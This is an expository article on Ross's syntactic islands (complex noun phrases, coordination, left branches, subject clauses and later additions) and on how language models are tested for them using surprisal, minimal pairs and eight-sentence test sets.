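# Testing language models on Ross's syntactic islands

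## Fillers, gaps and islands, and how a language model can be tested on them

In syntax, an island is a part of a sentence from which speakers cannot form a question or a relative clause. John R. Ross introduced the term and described the main types in his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Constraints on Variables in Syntax* (1967), and linguists have argued over their cause ever since. More recently, researchers have used islands to test language models, which are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. Nobody teaches these limits to English speakers or to language models, so a model that follows them must have learned them from ordinary text.

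### A dependency with no fixed length

*What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (Wilcox, Levy and colleagues, 2018) used the sentence "I know what the lion devoured __ at sunrise" in one of the early tests of this kind. The verb "devoured" needs an object, but none follows it, so readers understand "what" as the thing devoured. Linguists call "what" the filler, the empty place (written "__") the gap, and the relation between them a filler-gap dependency. Each requires the other, so "I know that the lion devoured at sunrise", which has no filler, and "I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise", which has no gap, are both ungrammatical.

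The same dependency also occurs outside questions. Sprouse and Hornstein, in *Experimental syntax and island effects*, list several other constructions, including relative clauses ("the car that John bought __") and topicalisation, where a speaker puts the topic first ("that car, I love __").

English sets no limit on the distance between a filler and its gap. Ross showed this with a series of questions that starts with "What did Bill buy __?" and adds one clause at a time until it reaches "What was it obvious that Harry said you had forced Bill to buy __?" Speakers can keep adding clauses until listeners can no longer follow, but Sprouse and Hornstein point out that listeners also have this trouble with very long sentences without a gap.

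Now suppose Bill bought potatoes and onions, and someone wants to ask about the onions:

- \*What did Bill buy potatoes and __?

Linguists mark a sentence that speakers reject with an asterisk. This one, also Ross's, has one clause and six words, less than half the length of the longest good question above, and anyone can work out what the speaker wants to know. Speakers reject it because the gap is in an island, in this case a pair joined by "and", with the gap inside one half.

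Ross treated the contrast as a problem about how to write grammatical rules. Roughly, a rule for English questions has to take a noun phrase from anywhere in the sentence and put it at the front. The rule can't list every sequence of words that may stand in between, because there are infinitely many, so it needs a variable that stands for any stretch of words. With an unrestricted variable, however, the rule also produces the potato question and infinitely many others like it, so Ross looked for general limits on the variable. In his theory the phrase literally moved, and an island was a place it could not leave. Linguists still speak of "extraction" from a phrase when a filler outside it belongs to a gap inside it, but they can use the word without believing that anything moves.

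### Grammatical and acceptable

We can find out that the potato question is bad only by asking speakers or consulting our own reactions as speakers. These reactions concern acceptability, which is whether a sentence sounds good. A sentence is grammatical if the rules in speakers' minds allow it. Nobody can observe those rules directly, so linguists propose them to explain speakers' reactions. According to Sprouse and Hornstein, grammaticality is at most one of the things that determine acceptability.

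A sentence can be grammatical without being acceptable. Most syntacticians call "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" grammatical, since it only puts one relative clause inside another, which English allows. Hardly anyone finds it acceptable, because readers run out of memory before they have matched the nouns to the verbs.

Islands might be like that, or they might not. A judgment comes at the end of everything a person does to understand a sentence, from building its structure to working out why someone would say it, and trouble at any stage can lower the verdict. Three explanations compete:

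- On the grammatical account, a rule of syntax excludes extraction from islands, however good the speaker's memory and however helpful the context.
- On the processing account, the grammar permits these sentences, and people reject them because keeping a filler in mind while working through a complicated structure is too much for them.
- On the discourse account, a filler draws attention to what it stands for, and the sentence jars when the gap lies in backgrounded material, meaning content that the speaker presupposes or treats as secondary.

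A single explanation need not cover every island. Some linguists who favour explanations based on memory and discourse for most islands still think a constraint of syntax or meaning is needed for those built with "and".

### What a language model computes

A language model takes the opening words of a text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Linzen and Baroni (2020), in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*, use the example "the children went outside to play". During training, the model receives the first five words, and its internal numbers are then adjusted slightly so that "play" gets a higher probability next time. Training requires only text, and nobody has to mark subjects, clauses or mistakes in it.

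Researchers usually convert these probabilities into surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of a word's probability in its context, measured in bits:

$$S(w) = -\log_2 P(w \mid \text{preceding words}), \quad \text{so a word with probability } 1/8 \text{ has } -\log_2(1/8) = 3 \text{ bits.}$$

Each halving of a word's probability adds one bit to its surprisal, and the surprisals of the words in a sentence add up to the surprisal of the sentence.

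This gives a way to look for a filler-gap dependency without asking the model any questions. Suppose a model gives "at" a probability of 1/4 after "I know what the lion devoured" and 1/64 after "I know that the lion devoured". The surprisals are 2 bits and 6 bits, so "what" makes the missing object 4 bits less surprising. Inside an island, the same filler should reduce surprisal much less. Wilcox and colleagues regarded a drop in this effect to zero as the strongest evidence, but accepted any statistically significant drop, because people do not reject every gap in an island outright.

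A low probability does not by itself make a sentence ungrammatical. Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was about as improbable as a sentence could be when he invented it in the 1950s, and speakers still recognise it as English. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give this old point a formal shape. They treat the probability of a string of words *s* as the product of two hidden things, the message *m* that someone wanted to express and whether that person put it into words according to the grammar (*g* = 1) or made an error (*g* = 0):

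$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\, P(g \mid m)\, P(m)$$

An unlikely message can therefore make a grammatical sentence less probable than an ungrammatical one. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, assigns higher surprisal to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom mention more than one moon. To reduce this problem, a test can use minimal pairs, each made of one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence that differ as little as possible. *P(m)* is then nearly the same for both sentences, so most of the remaining difference in probability comes from grammar.

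Hu and colleagues tested the idea on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. When they pooled the English sentences and tried to separate the grammatical ones from the ungrammatical ones by probability, the two groups overlapped heavily. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, no scoring method exceeded 0.75. Yet the same models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in roughly 80% of minimal pairs. Critics reply that people can judge a sentence without comparing it with another, which is a real difference between the two procedures. But the overlap is weak evidence against the models' grammar, since the formula predicts it even for a model that has learned the grammar well.

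Hu and colleagues argue that asking a chatbot whether a sentence is grammatical underestimates what models know. A model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical" could have learned English syntax as thoroughly as any other model, but it would still fail this test.

### Why islands are a demanding test

Text contains many acceptable filler-gap dependencies and almost no unacceptable ones, but a sentence's absence from text doesn't show that it is unacceptable. Ross's question about what Harry said you had forced Bill to buy is acceptable, though it had very likely never appeared in print before 1967. From its training text alone, without labels, a model has to distinguish unseen sentences that are merely new from those that are unacceptable.

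A learner who meets gaps one clause down, then two, then three, could reasonably but wrongly conclude that a gap may occur at any depth in any kind of phrase. That rule fits every good sentence, but it would also allow the potato question. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) describes children as being in the same position, since their input is compatible with unrestricted dependencies and they get no explicit correction. Yet in experiments, children show some sensitivity to islands from about the age of three. Linguists have long used this as an argument for innate knowledge of grammar.

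*Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026) contrasts "I know what he hates art and loves __", which sounds wrong, with "I know what he looked down and saw __", which most people accept. Both have a gap in the second of two verb phrases joined by "and", so a model that rejected all such gaps would wrongly reject the "looked down and saw" sentence.

### When a model has internalised an island

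A model passes a test when it gives the potato question a low probability, but it may do so only because the sentence ends in "and", which sentences rarely do. Saying that a model has internalised a restriction is a stronger claim. It means that the model applies the restriction to new sentences and constructions, observes its exceptions, and does not owe its success to surface cues. The evidence can be grouped into four kinds: separation, generalisation, exceptions and mechanism. Each rules out a simpler explanation of the result, and a model need not show them in that order.

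Separation means that the model tells good sentences from bad ones in well-matched sets. Wilcox and colleagues showed this in 2018 with two recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sentence word by word and carries a running summary forward. The link between filler and gap weakened inside several kinds of island, though neither network learned the limit on gaps inside subjects. They also tested a model that looks only at the four preceding words. It showed no link between filler and gap even in the basic tests without islands, so counts of short word sequences cannot explain the networks' results. The results could still reflect other shortcuts. Linzen and Baroni record an argument from the same period that non-grammatical factors could produce what looks like an island effect.

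To generalise, a model has to apply the restriction to constructions that look different. Ross found that, with a couple of troublesome exceptions, every rule of the relevant kind obeyed the same constraints, so a speaker who rejects the potato question also rejects "Onions, Bill bought potatoes and __". *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) pairs "Who did the teacher like __?" with "The author, the teacher liked __" to show the same dependency in two constructions. The second construction, topicalisation, is a useful check because it has no question word, so a model that had only learned what tends to follow "who" and "what" could not use that knowledge.

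Some gaps inside islands are acceptable. "What did Bill buy __ and eat __?" has a gap in each half of the pair joined by "and", which linguists call across-the-board extraction. In "Which report did you file __ without reading __?" the gap after "reading" is acceptable only because there is also one after "file", and linguists call it a parasitic gap. A model that penalized every gap inside an island would score well on the bad sentences but wrongly reject these. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* reports that models missed both exceptions in tests published in 2024. Later evidence is more favorable to models on the looser exceptions with "and". Boguraev and Mahowald compared 25 models with ratings from 442 people, using 33 verb pairs that ranged from clearly good to clearly bad. The more acceptable people found an extraction, the more strongly the models tended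 to link filler and gap, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.80.

The last level, mechanism, concerns what happens inside the model. Boguraev and Mahowald ran models on pairs such as "I saw what she got" and "I saw that she got", then copied a single component of the internal activity from one run into the other. If the copy changes the predicted next word from "the" to a full stop, that component helps to produce the dependency. They found such components in ordinary sentences, then tried them on sentences like "I saw what she went back and got". The copies worked there too, and worked better the more readily the model allowed the extraction. So in the three small models they examined this closely, extraction from a pair joined by "and" seems to use the ordinary filler-gap mechanism, which is partly blocked in the unacceptable cases.

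Other work on models' internal states studies grammaticality in general. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, averaged the internal states that grammatical sentences produce, did the same for ungrammatical ones, and used the difference between the averages to classify new sentences. This worked across 25 models and carried over from one grammatical phenomenon to another. It shows that the internal states contain information about grammaticality, but not that the models use it to predict words.

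Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, tested whether language models use internal features to detect ungrammatical sentences. Their six models preferred the good sentence in 74 to 80% of pairs from BLiMP, a large collection of English minimal pairs that includes islands. They then looked for features that were more active on bad sentences and set them to zero. If those features detected errors, this should make bad sentences more probable and leave good ones unchanged. Bad sentences often did become more probable, but the good ones usually changed too, and only one phenomenon in one model, GPT-2, met all the criteria with statistical significance. For islands in GPT-2, both kinds of sentence instead became less probable, by nearly the same amount.

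Hardy and Padó acknowledge that their method may have missed island detectors spread over several layers of the network. The network may also have no island detectors at all. If Boguraev and Mahowald are right about "and", a model can reject an island sentence without a detector, because the usual link between filler and gap fails to form.

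## Which islands to test: Ross's list and what was added to it

Several linguists identified the islands used in tests of language models. Ross described four types in 1967. Noam Chomsky had found another a few years earlier, and others extended the list in the 1970s and 1980s. Test writers need to know these origins because each type has its own definition and exceptions. If a test sentence falls under an exception, a model's correct answer can be scored as wrong.

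### The A-over-A principle

In a paper for a 1962 congress, Chomsky proposed what linguists call the A-over-A principle. When a phrase sits inside a larger phrase of the same category, a rule for that category can apply only to the larger one. In "He will put the chair between some table and some sofa", for example, "some sofa" is a noun phrase inside a larger noun phrase, "some table and some sofa". A rule that moves noun phrases can move the whole pair but not "some sofa" alone. The principle therefore correctly excludes "What sofa will he put the chair between some table and __?"

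Ross listed six kinds of bad sentence that the principle correctly ruled out, but he showed that it also ruled out acceptable constructions. For example, English speakers accept "reports which the government prescribes the height of the lettering on the covers of __", where the gap lies inside three noun phrases, one within another. The principle would allow only the version that moves the largest phrase, "reports the height of the lettering on the covers of which the government prescribes". Chomsky himself had already noticed simpler counterexamples, such as "Who would you approve of my seeing __?"

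The principle was also too weak, since it allows this sentence:

- \*The lute which Henry plays __ and sings madrigals is warped.

Here "and" joins two verb phrases, "plays the lute" and "sings madrigals". No larger noun phrase surrounds "the lute", so the principle does not prevent it from moving. Ross could find no way to repair the principle, so he replaced it with several narrower constraints, each tied to a particular kind of phrase. Together, these had to cover all six old cases and the new ones.

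### Complex noun phrases

The Complex Noun Phrase Constraint applies to a clause inside a noun phrase. If the noun phrase is built around an ordinary noun, nothing in the clause can move out of the noun phrase. Ross gave examples like these:

- the hat which I believed that Otto was wearing __
- \*the hat which I believed the claim that Otto was wearing __
- \*Who does Phineas know a girl who is jealous of __?

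The two hat phrases differ only in the words "the claim", which hardly change the meaning. In the question about Phineas, the gap is in a relative clause. Ross covered both constructions with one constraint because they have a similar structure, a noun with a clause attached. A shortened relative clause is still an island, so "Who does Phineas know a girl jealous of __?" is no better.

Ross restricted the constraint to ordinary nouns because he accepted "a hat which I'm going to see to it that my wife buys __". In his analysis, "it" and the following clause form a noun phrase, but "it" has no content of its own, so the phrase isn't an island. He found a parallel in Japanese, where a phrase can move out of a clause attached to *koto* (roughly "thing") but not out of one attached to *syutyoo* ("claim"). He noted, however, that some speakers seem to accept both.

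Another exception gave Ross more trouble. "The money which I am discussing the claim that the company squandered __" is bad, but it is much better with "making" in place of "discussing". Many speakers fully accept "the money which I have a feeling that the company will squander __". "Make the claim" means little more than "claim", and "have a feeling" little more than "feel", so Ross suspected that these expressions have a different underlying structure from other nouns with clauses. He had some independent evidence. Speakers can leave out "that" after "I have a feeling", which they can't do after "the proof", and nobody says "Myron is making Suzie's claim". But he couldn't find a rule that worked and left the problem open. A test of complex noun phrases should avoid these expressions, or use them only to see whether a model makes the distinction that speakers make.

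### Coordinate structures

The Coordinate Structure Constraint applies to conjuncts, the phrases joined by "and" or "or". It bans moving a conjunct, as the sofa question does, and moving anything out of a conjunct, as the lute sentence does. The lute sentence was Ross's main reason for a separate constraint, since neither the A-over-A principle nor the Complex Noun Phrase Constraint excludes it.

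The difference between the two bans is useful in a test. The question about Bill's potatoes lacks a whole conjunct, so its final "and" makes the violation obvious. The violation in the lute sentence is less obvious because "plays and sings" is an ordinary sequence of words.

Ross recorded a well-known exception himself:

- Here's the whisky which I went to the store and bought __.
- \*Here's the whisky which I went to the store and Mike bought __.

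Ross argued that "went to the store and bought" isn't ordinary coordination, because it can mean "went to the store to buy". The exception disappears when that meaning is impossible. It fails if the second verb describes a state ("the tall nurse who Tony has a Fiat and yearns for __"), is negative ("the shirts which I went to the movies and didn't pick up __"), or is in a different tense ("the excellent whisky which I went to the store and have bought __"). He had no analysis of "Which dress has she gone and ruined __ now?" or "the screw which I've got to try and find __".

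Ross wrote that he knew of no test for coordinate structure other than the constraint itself, which weakens this defence. If an acceptable gap is enough to show that "and" isn't really coordinating, then no acceptable sentence can count against the constraint. Ross did admit that the exceptions might mean it was "simply wrong". The graded ratings that Boguraev and Mahowald collected also make it harder to draw a sharp line between real and apparent coordination.

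The other exception is across-the-board extraction, which Ross illustrated with a phrase that moves to the right:

- Tom picked __, and I washed __, and Suzie will prepare __, these grapes.
- \*Tom picked __, and I washed some turnips, and Suzie will prepare __, these grapes.

Ross thought relative clauses worked the same way. He also noticed that rules that only rearrange words within a conjunct, such as the passive, can apply to one conjunct and not another. Only rules that take something out of the coordination have to apply to every conjunct.

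### Left branches

The Left Branch Condition applies to a noun phrase at the left edge of a larger noun phrase, such as a possessor. It can't move away and leave the rest behind:

- Whose book did you find __?
- \*Whose did you find __ book?

The whole larger phrase has to move. Ross called this pied piping, a name Robin Lakoff suggested to him. When possessors are stacked, all of them have to move, as in "the boy whose guardian's employer we elected __ president".

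Ross stated the condition once, for the whole language, because it holds for questions, relative clauses, topicalisation and even a rule that moves long noun phrases to the right. He also used it to explain why English speakers ask "How sane is Peter?" and not "How is Peter sane?", which is possible but asks in what way Peter is sane. For this explanation he had to assume that adjectives start out inside noun phrases. Few linguists would accept that assumption today, though the contrast between the two questions is real.

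The Left Branch Condition doesn't hold in every language. Russian and Latin allow the equivalent of "Whose are you reading book?", so an English left-branch test translated into Russian needs a different answer key. Ross proposed that each language has its own list of such constraints and put the Left Branch Condition on the English list, but he thought the constraints on complex noun phrases and coordinate structures held in all languages.

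### Clauses as subjects

The Sentential Subject Constraint prevents movement out of a clause that serves as a subject. Ross compared three ways of describing the same teacher:

- the teacher who the reporters expected that the principal would fire __
- the teacher who it was expected by the reporters that the principal would fire __
- \*the teacher who that the principal would fire __ was expected by the reporters

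In the bad phrase, the clause about the principal is the subject of "was expected". The same gap is acceptable when "it" is the subject and the clause comes at the end.

The bad phrase is also very hard to read, because one clause interrupts another. Ross considered whether this clumsiness could be the whole explanation. To find out, he compared two phrases with the same interruption:

- ?the nurse who that I brought this hat seemed strange to __
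- \*the hat which that I brought __ seemed strange to the nurse

He found the nurse version awkward but possible to understand, and the hat version "beyond intonational help". Only the hat version has its gap inside the subject clause, so the interruption can't explain the difference. This is one linguist's judgment of one pair of sentences, but later experiments that try to separate islands from general difficulty use much the same reasoning.

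Ross considered a ban on movement out of all subjects and rejected it, because he accepted "Of which cars were the hoods damaged by the explosion?" The subject there is a phrase, "the hoods of which cars", not a clause. He added in a footnote that "Which cars were the hoods of __ damaged by the explosion?" is bad, which he attributed to a separate restriction against leaving the preposition behind. Like the Left Branch Condition, the Sentential Subject Constraint varies between languages, and Japanese doesn't have it.

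### The bound on movement to the right

One of the six A-over-A cases was still unexplained. It involved phrases that move to the right, as "of this article" does in "A review came out yesterday of this article". Ross placed such a sentence inside a larger one:

- That a review came out yesterday of this article is catastrophic.
- \*That a review came out yesterday is catastrophic of this article.

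The phrase can move to the end of its own clause but no further. Ross proposed that this limit applies to every rule that moves something to the right past a stretch of any length, and linguists later named it the Right Roof Constraint. Movement to the left has no such general limit, as Ross's questions with more and more clauses show.

The bound on rightward movement constrains long-distance dependencies, but it isn't another type of island to test. An island is a particular kind of phrase, whereas the bound applies to any clause and depends only on the direction of movement. It also needs a different measurement. In a question, the filler comes first, so the model can use it to predict a gap. With rightward movement, the gap comes first, and the test has to measure whether the model accepts a later "of this article" as belonging to "a review".

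### Why a pronoun makes the sentence good

Some constructions put a phrase at the front of a sentence and ignore islands altogether. In topicalisation, the phrase leaves a gap. In left dislocation, it leaves a pronoun:

- \*My father, I hardly ever see __ and my mother.
- My father, I hardly ever see him and my mother.

Ross found that a pronoun has this effect in every type of island he described. "My wife, somebody stole her handbag last night" has the pronoun on a left branch, and "a guy who for him to stay in school would be stupid" has it in a subject clause. He observed that almost everyone uses relative clauses like the second one in speech, although prescriptive grammarians disapprove of them. They are the normal kind of relative clause in several dialects of Arabic.

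Ross distinguished chopping rules, which leave nothing behind, from copying rules, which leave a pronoun. He claimed that islands restrict chopping rules but not copying rules. This changed the theory substantially, because it means that an island blocks only certain kinds of connection between a phrase inside it and one outside.

The version with a pronoun can serve as a control condition. If a model shows no link between "my father" and a gap before "and my mother", it may have learned the constraint, or it may have failed to retain "my father" through a complicated sentence. The pronoun version has the same structure and nearly the same words. If the model still assigns a higher probability to "him" than to "her" there, it has retained the information about the father, so a failure to retain it can't explain the missing link to the gap.

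Wilcox, Levy and Futrell (2019), in *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?*, used this kind of control. They compared "The actress said whether they insulted her friends" with the same sentence containing "his", and measured how much more surprising "his" was. They wrote 30 such items for each of six island types, half with feminine nouns and half with masculine ones. In embedded questions, for example, the models' expectation about gender persisted, but the link between filler and gap weakened.

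This control is looser than Ross's pair. "The actress" is an ordinary subject, not a filler, and "her friends" could be some other woman's friends. In left dislocation, the pronoun has to refer to the phrase at the front, so the comparison with a gap is closer. But left dislocation is uncommon in edited writing, and a model trained mostly on such text might assign the whole construction a low probability. The test should therefore compare one pronoun with another rather than with a gap.

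The choice of word matters too, because some dependencies obey islands even though nothing moves. "Anyone" usually needs a negative word earlier in the sentence, and Ross found that the negative word can't reach into a complex noun phrase:

- Waldo didn't report that anyone had left.
- \*Waldo didn't report the possibility that anyone had left.

Ross concluded that islands restrict movement that leaves a gap, rules that change the form of a word, and rules that delete a repeated phrase in only one direction. Reflexives such as "himself" also mostly obey islands, so ordinary pronouns are the safe choice for a control.

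Sentences with "anyone" could instead test whether a model applies an island constraint beyond filler-gap dependencies. This test has limits, because Ross accepted "I hope I'm not treading on anyone's toes", where "anyone's" is on a left branch.

### Embedded questions

The wh-island is older than the thesis. It is named after question words, most of which begin with "wh". Chomsky proposed in *Current Issues in Linguistic Theory* (1964) that the rule moving question words and relative pronouns can apply only once to each basic sentence. This rules out "What did he wonder where John put __?", because "where" has already moved to the front of the embedded question.

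Ross thought this too strict. He found "a book which I can't figure out how to read __" more or less acceptable, and generally preferred embedded questions with an infinitive to those with a finite verb, such as "a book which I can't figure out why he read __", though he couldn't say why. But he agreed that Chomsky's example was completely unacceptable, and acknowledged that none of his own constraints excluded it. So he discussed wh-islands in the thesis, but credited them to Chomsky and left them out of his own system.

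Chomsky returned to the problem in 1973 with a principle called subjacency. Under this principle, a phrase moves in steps, and no single step can cross more than one boundary of certain kinds. In his 1977 version, these boundaries were clauses and noun phrases. In "What did he think John put __ there?", the filler can stop at the front of the lower clause before moving on. In an embedded question, another question word already occupies that place, so the filler would have to cross two clause boundaries at once. A complex noun phrase adds a noun-phrase boundary, which causes the same problem. Subjacency therefore treated two separate islands as results of one restriction.

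### Subjects and adjuncts

In 1973, Chomsky also proposed the wider subject condition that Ross had rejected. It makes every subject an island, whether it is a clause or a phrase:

- Who did Mary hear a rumour about __?
- \*Who did a rumour about __ upset Mary?

Ross's question about the car hoods is still a problem for this condition. It differs from the rumour question in that its verb is passive and the preposition moves with the question word. Some later linguists have argued that subjects of passive verbs are easier to extract from because they start out as objects. A test that mixes subjects of passive and active verbs may therefore produce an average that describes neither kind.

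An adjunct is an optional addition to a sentence, such as a clause beginning with "after" or "because". Ray Cattell made adjuncts part of a general account of islands in 1976. C.-T. James Huang followed in 1982 with a condition that allows extraction only from phrases that stand in a close relation to a verb or similar word, as objects do. Subjects and adjuncts both lack that relation, so Huang could treat them as one kind of island. Wilcox and colleagues tested adjuncts in 2019 with sentences of this kind:

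- I know what the clerk left __ in the wrong drawer.
- \*I know what the customer complained after the clerk left __ in the wrong drawer.

Ross never stated a constraint on adjuncts, but his thesis already contained some of the relevant facts. He marked "the deed which I want to peruse that contract before filing away __" as bad. He found "the contract which I wanted to peruse __ before filing away __" only slightly doubtful, which makes it an early example of a parasitic gap. He also noticed that a pronoun in place of the gap helps, as in "a movie which you'll laugh yourself sick if you see it".

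Ross came close to ruling out movement from adjunct clauses when he discussed Janet Dean's proposal that nothing can move out of any subordinate clause. The proposal would also have made two of his own constraints unnecessary. Ross called it "a bold and important hypothesis" but decided against it, partly because it excluded acceptable phrases such as "the only hat which it bothers me for her to wear __".

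The thesis credits two further types to other people. Dean had found that speakers reject "Which hat did Mike quip that she never wore __?", although the same question with "believe" is fine. Paul Kiparsky had found a similar contrast between "What did Bill allege that Roger had eaten __?", which is good, and the same question with "confirm", which is doubtful at best. Linguists call verbs like "confirm" factive, because someone who says that Bill confirmed something also accepts that it is true. Both types make the grammatical account harder to defend as a complete explanation, because changing the verb makes the gap less acceptable even though the sentence structure seems to stay the same.

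### Which of the tested islands are Ross's

Near the end of his thesis, Ross names four kinds of phrase that divide a sentence into islands: complex noun phrases, coordinate structures, noun phrases on left branches, and subject clauses. (For him, an island was the region within which a rule could operate, and the present meaning came later.) Wilcox and colleagues wrote in their 2018 paper that Ross identified five positions in which gaps are not allowed, but the thesis doesn't support that number. The bound on rightward movement would be a fifth constraint, but it doesn't describe a position for a gap, and wh-islands, which would be a fifth position, came from Chomsky.

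Of the four island types tested in 2018, only complex noun phrases come from Ross's list. The others were wh-islands, adjuncts and subjects. The subjects can't have been Ross's subject clauses, because Wilcox and colleagues described subject clauses as untested a year later. The 2019 paper added subject clauses, coordinate structures and left branches, so the two papers together cover all four of Ross's types and three others.

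The miscount doesn't affect the measurements, but it could mislead someone who reads the 2018 results as a score on Ross's constraints. For instance, Ross had considered and rejected the restriction on subjects that the networks failed on.

### Strong and weak islands

Later linguists also sorted islands by what can get out of them. A strong island doesn't normally allow any gap, apart from special cases such as parasitic gaps. A weak island allows some fillers and blocks others. Phrases that ask about a particular thing, such as "which car", usually get out more easily than "how" or "why":

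- Which car did she wonder how to fix __?
- \*How did she wonder which car to fix __?

Many speakers tolerate the question about the car. The question with "how" is unacceptable if "how" refers to fixing the car, but acceptable if it refers to wondering. Ross's remarks about "a book which I can't figure out how to read __" fit this pattern, though he didn't use these terms.

The labels are rough. Linguists usually call adjuncts strong islands, but many speakers accept "What did she arrive whistling __?", where the adjunct has no finite verb. The labels also don't measure how bad a sentence sounds, since the "how" question above is as bad as many strong-island violations.

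Strong islands are better for a first test because the expected answer depends less on the filler. In a weak island, a model that gives "which car" a fair probability and "how" almost none may be behaving as speakers do, and averaging over both fillers would hide the difference.

| Island | Origin | Unacceptable or doubtful example | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex noun phrase | Ross, 1967 | the hat which I believed the claim that Otto was wearing __ | Strong |
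| Coordinate structure | Ross, 1967 | the lute which Henry plays __ and sings madrigals | Strong |
| Left branch | Ross, 1967 | Whose did you find __ book? | Strong in English; absent in Russian and Latin |
| Subject clause | Ross, 1967 | the teacher who that the principal would fire __ was expected by the reporters | Strong |
| Embedded question (wh-island) | Chomsky, 1964 | What did he wonder where John put __? | Weak |
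| Any subject | Chomsky, 1973 | Who did a rumour about __ upset Mary? | Strong |
| Adjunct | Cattell, 1976; Huang, 1982 | what the customer complained after the clerk left __ in the wrong drawer | Strong, with exceptions |
| Clause under a factive verb | Kiparsky, reported by Ross in 1967 | What did Bill confirm that Roger had eaten __? | Weak |

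## Writing the test sentences for each island type

A model can assign a low probability for reasons other than grammar, so researchers write sets of sentences that share almost all their words and differ only in whether they have a filler, whether they have a gap, and where the gap is.

### From four sentences to eight

Wilcox and colleagues built their 2018 tests from sets of four:

- I know that the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise. (no filler, no gap)
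- \*I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise. (filler only)
- \*I know that the lion devoured __ at sunrise. (gap only)
- I know what the lion devoured __ at sunrise. (both)

The model reads these sentences without the asterisks and underscores. If it has learned the dependency, changing "that" to "what" makes "a gazelle" more surprising, because "what" makes a gap likely there, and makes "at sunrise" less surprising when the object is missing.

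Using four sentences also controls for unwanted differences, such as how rare a word sequence is. "Devoured at" is rare, which raises the surprisal of "at" regardless of what grammar the model has learned. But the sequence occurs in both sentences with a gap, so its rarity cancels out when we compare them.

A set like this shows only whether a model links a filler to a gap in an ordinary position. To test an island, we add four more sentences in which the gap position lies inside the island. (Psycholinguists use a related design with people, but vary the length of the dependency instead of the presence of a filler.) A grammar with islands sorts the eight sentences like this:

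| Filler | Gap | Ordinary position | Inside an island |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Good | Good |
| Yes | No | Bad | Bad |
| No | Yes | Bad | Bad |
| Yes | Yes | Good | Bad |

The two columns differ only in the last row, but the predictions for surprisal also differ in the second. Both sentences in that row are bad because "what" never gets a gap, but they become ungrammatical at different points. In the ordinary position, the object is surprising. Inside an island, no gap is possible, so "what" shouldn't affect the surprisal of the object, and the sentence becomes ungrammatical only when it ends without a gap somewhere else. A grammar with islands therefore predicts that changing "that" to "what" affects surprisal at the object in the ordinary column but has little effect in the island column. A grammar without islands predicts the same effect in both.

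### Two sets for complex noun phrases

Ross's Complex Noun Phrase Constraint covers relative clauses and clauses after nouns such as "claim", but published test sets often include only relative clauses. Wilcox and colleagues used "the painting that depicted __", and *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* gives the example "What did Ruth who helped __ like the girl?" A model could pass such tests and still fail on clauses after "claim". A relative clause already contains a gap, so the model may have learned only that a clause seldom has two gaps.

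Here is a full set for relative clauses:

| | Ordinary clause | Relative clause |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | I know that the baker said that the dog devoured the cake during the party. | I know that the baker chased the dog that devoured the cake during the party. |
| Filler only | \*I know what the baker said that the dog devoured the cake during the party. | \*I know what the baker chased the dog that devoured the cake during the party. |
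| Gap only | \*I know that the baker said that the dog devoured __ during the party. | \*I know that the baker chased the dog that devoured __ during the party. |
| Both | I know what the baker said that the dog devoured __ during the party. | \*I know what the baker chased the dog that devoured __ during the party. |

The gap comes after the same number of words in both columns, and the same words follow it. In the island column, "the dog" has to be the understood subject of "devoured". If the relative clause were "the cake that the dog devoured __", "the cake" would fill the gap, and the sentence would be grammatical without "what".

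The second set uses "the claim that". The phrase "from Leeds" in the ordinary column makes up for the two extra words in the island column:

| | Ordinary clause | Clause after "the claim" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | I know that the baker from Leeds believed that the dog devoured the cake during the party. | I know that the baker believed the claim that the dog devoured the cake during the party. |
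| Filler only | \*I know what the baker from Leeds believed that the dog devoured the cake during the party. | \*I know what the baker believed the claim that the dog devoured the cake during the party. |
| Gap only | \*I know that the baker from Leeds believed that the dog devoured __ during the party. | #I know that the baker believed the claim that the dog devoured __ during the party. |
| Both | I know what the baker from Leeds believed that the dog devoured __ during the party. | \*I know what the baker believed the claim that the dog devoured __ during the party. |

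The sentence marked # is grammatical but absurd. "That" can also introduce a relative clause, so English allows "the claim that the dog devoured __", in which the dog eats a claim. With "destroyed" instead of "devoured", the sentence would make sense. The gap would then be unsurprising even without a filler, and adding "what" could hardly make it less surprising, so a model that had never learned the constraint would appear to show an island effect. Verbs like "devoured" reduce this risk but may not remove it. Reporting the sentences without gaps separately is therefore worthwhile, since they don't have the ambiguity.

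### Coordination, subject clauses, wh-clauses and adjuncts

For four other islands, the table below gives only the sentences with both a filler and a gap. The other six in each set come from replacing the filler with "that", filling the gap, or doing both.

| Island | Permitted gap | Gap inside the island |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | I know what the critic who hates opera adores __ in private. | \*I know what the critic hates opera and adores __ in private. |
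| Subject clause | I know who it will be trivial for the seniors to defeat __ next week. | \*I know who for the seniors to defeat __ next week will be trivial. |
| Wh-clause | I know what Alex revealed that your friend devoured __ at the party. | \*I know what Alex revealed whether your friend devoured __ at the party. |
| Adjunct | I know what the patron was sure that the librarian placed __ on the wrong shelf. | \*I know what the patron was mad after the librarian placed __ on the wrong shelf. |

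Most of these sentences adapt items by Wilcox and colleagues, with closer matching. Their coordination sentence, "I know what the man bought the painting and __ at the antique shop", lacks a whole conjunct, which leaves the conspicuous sequence "and at". The version here puts the gap inside the second conjunct. Its verbs describe states, so Ross's exception for phrases like "went to the store and bought" doesn't apply. People should still rate each pair of verbs before it goes into a test, as they did for Boguraev and Mahowald.

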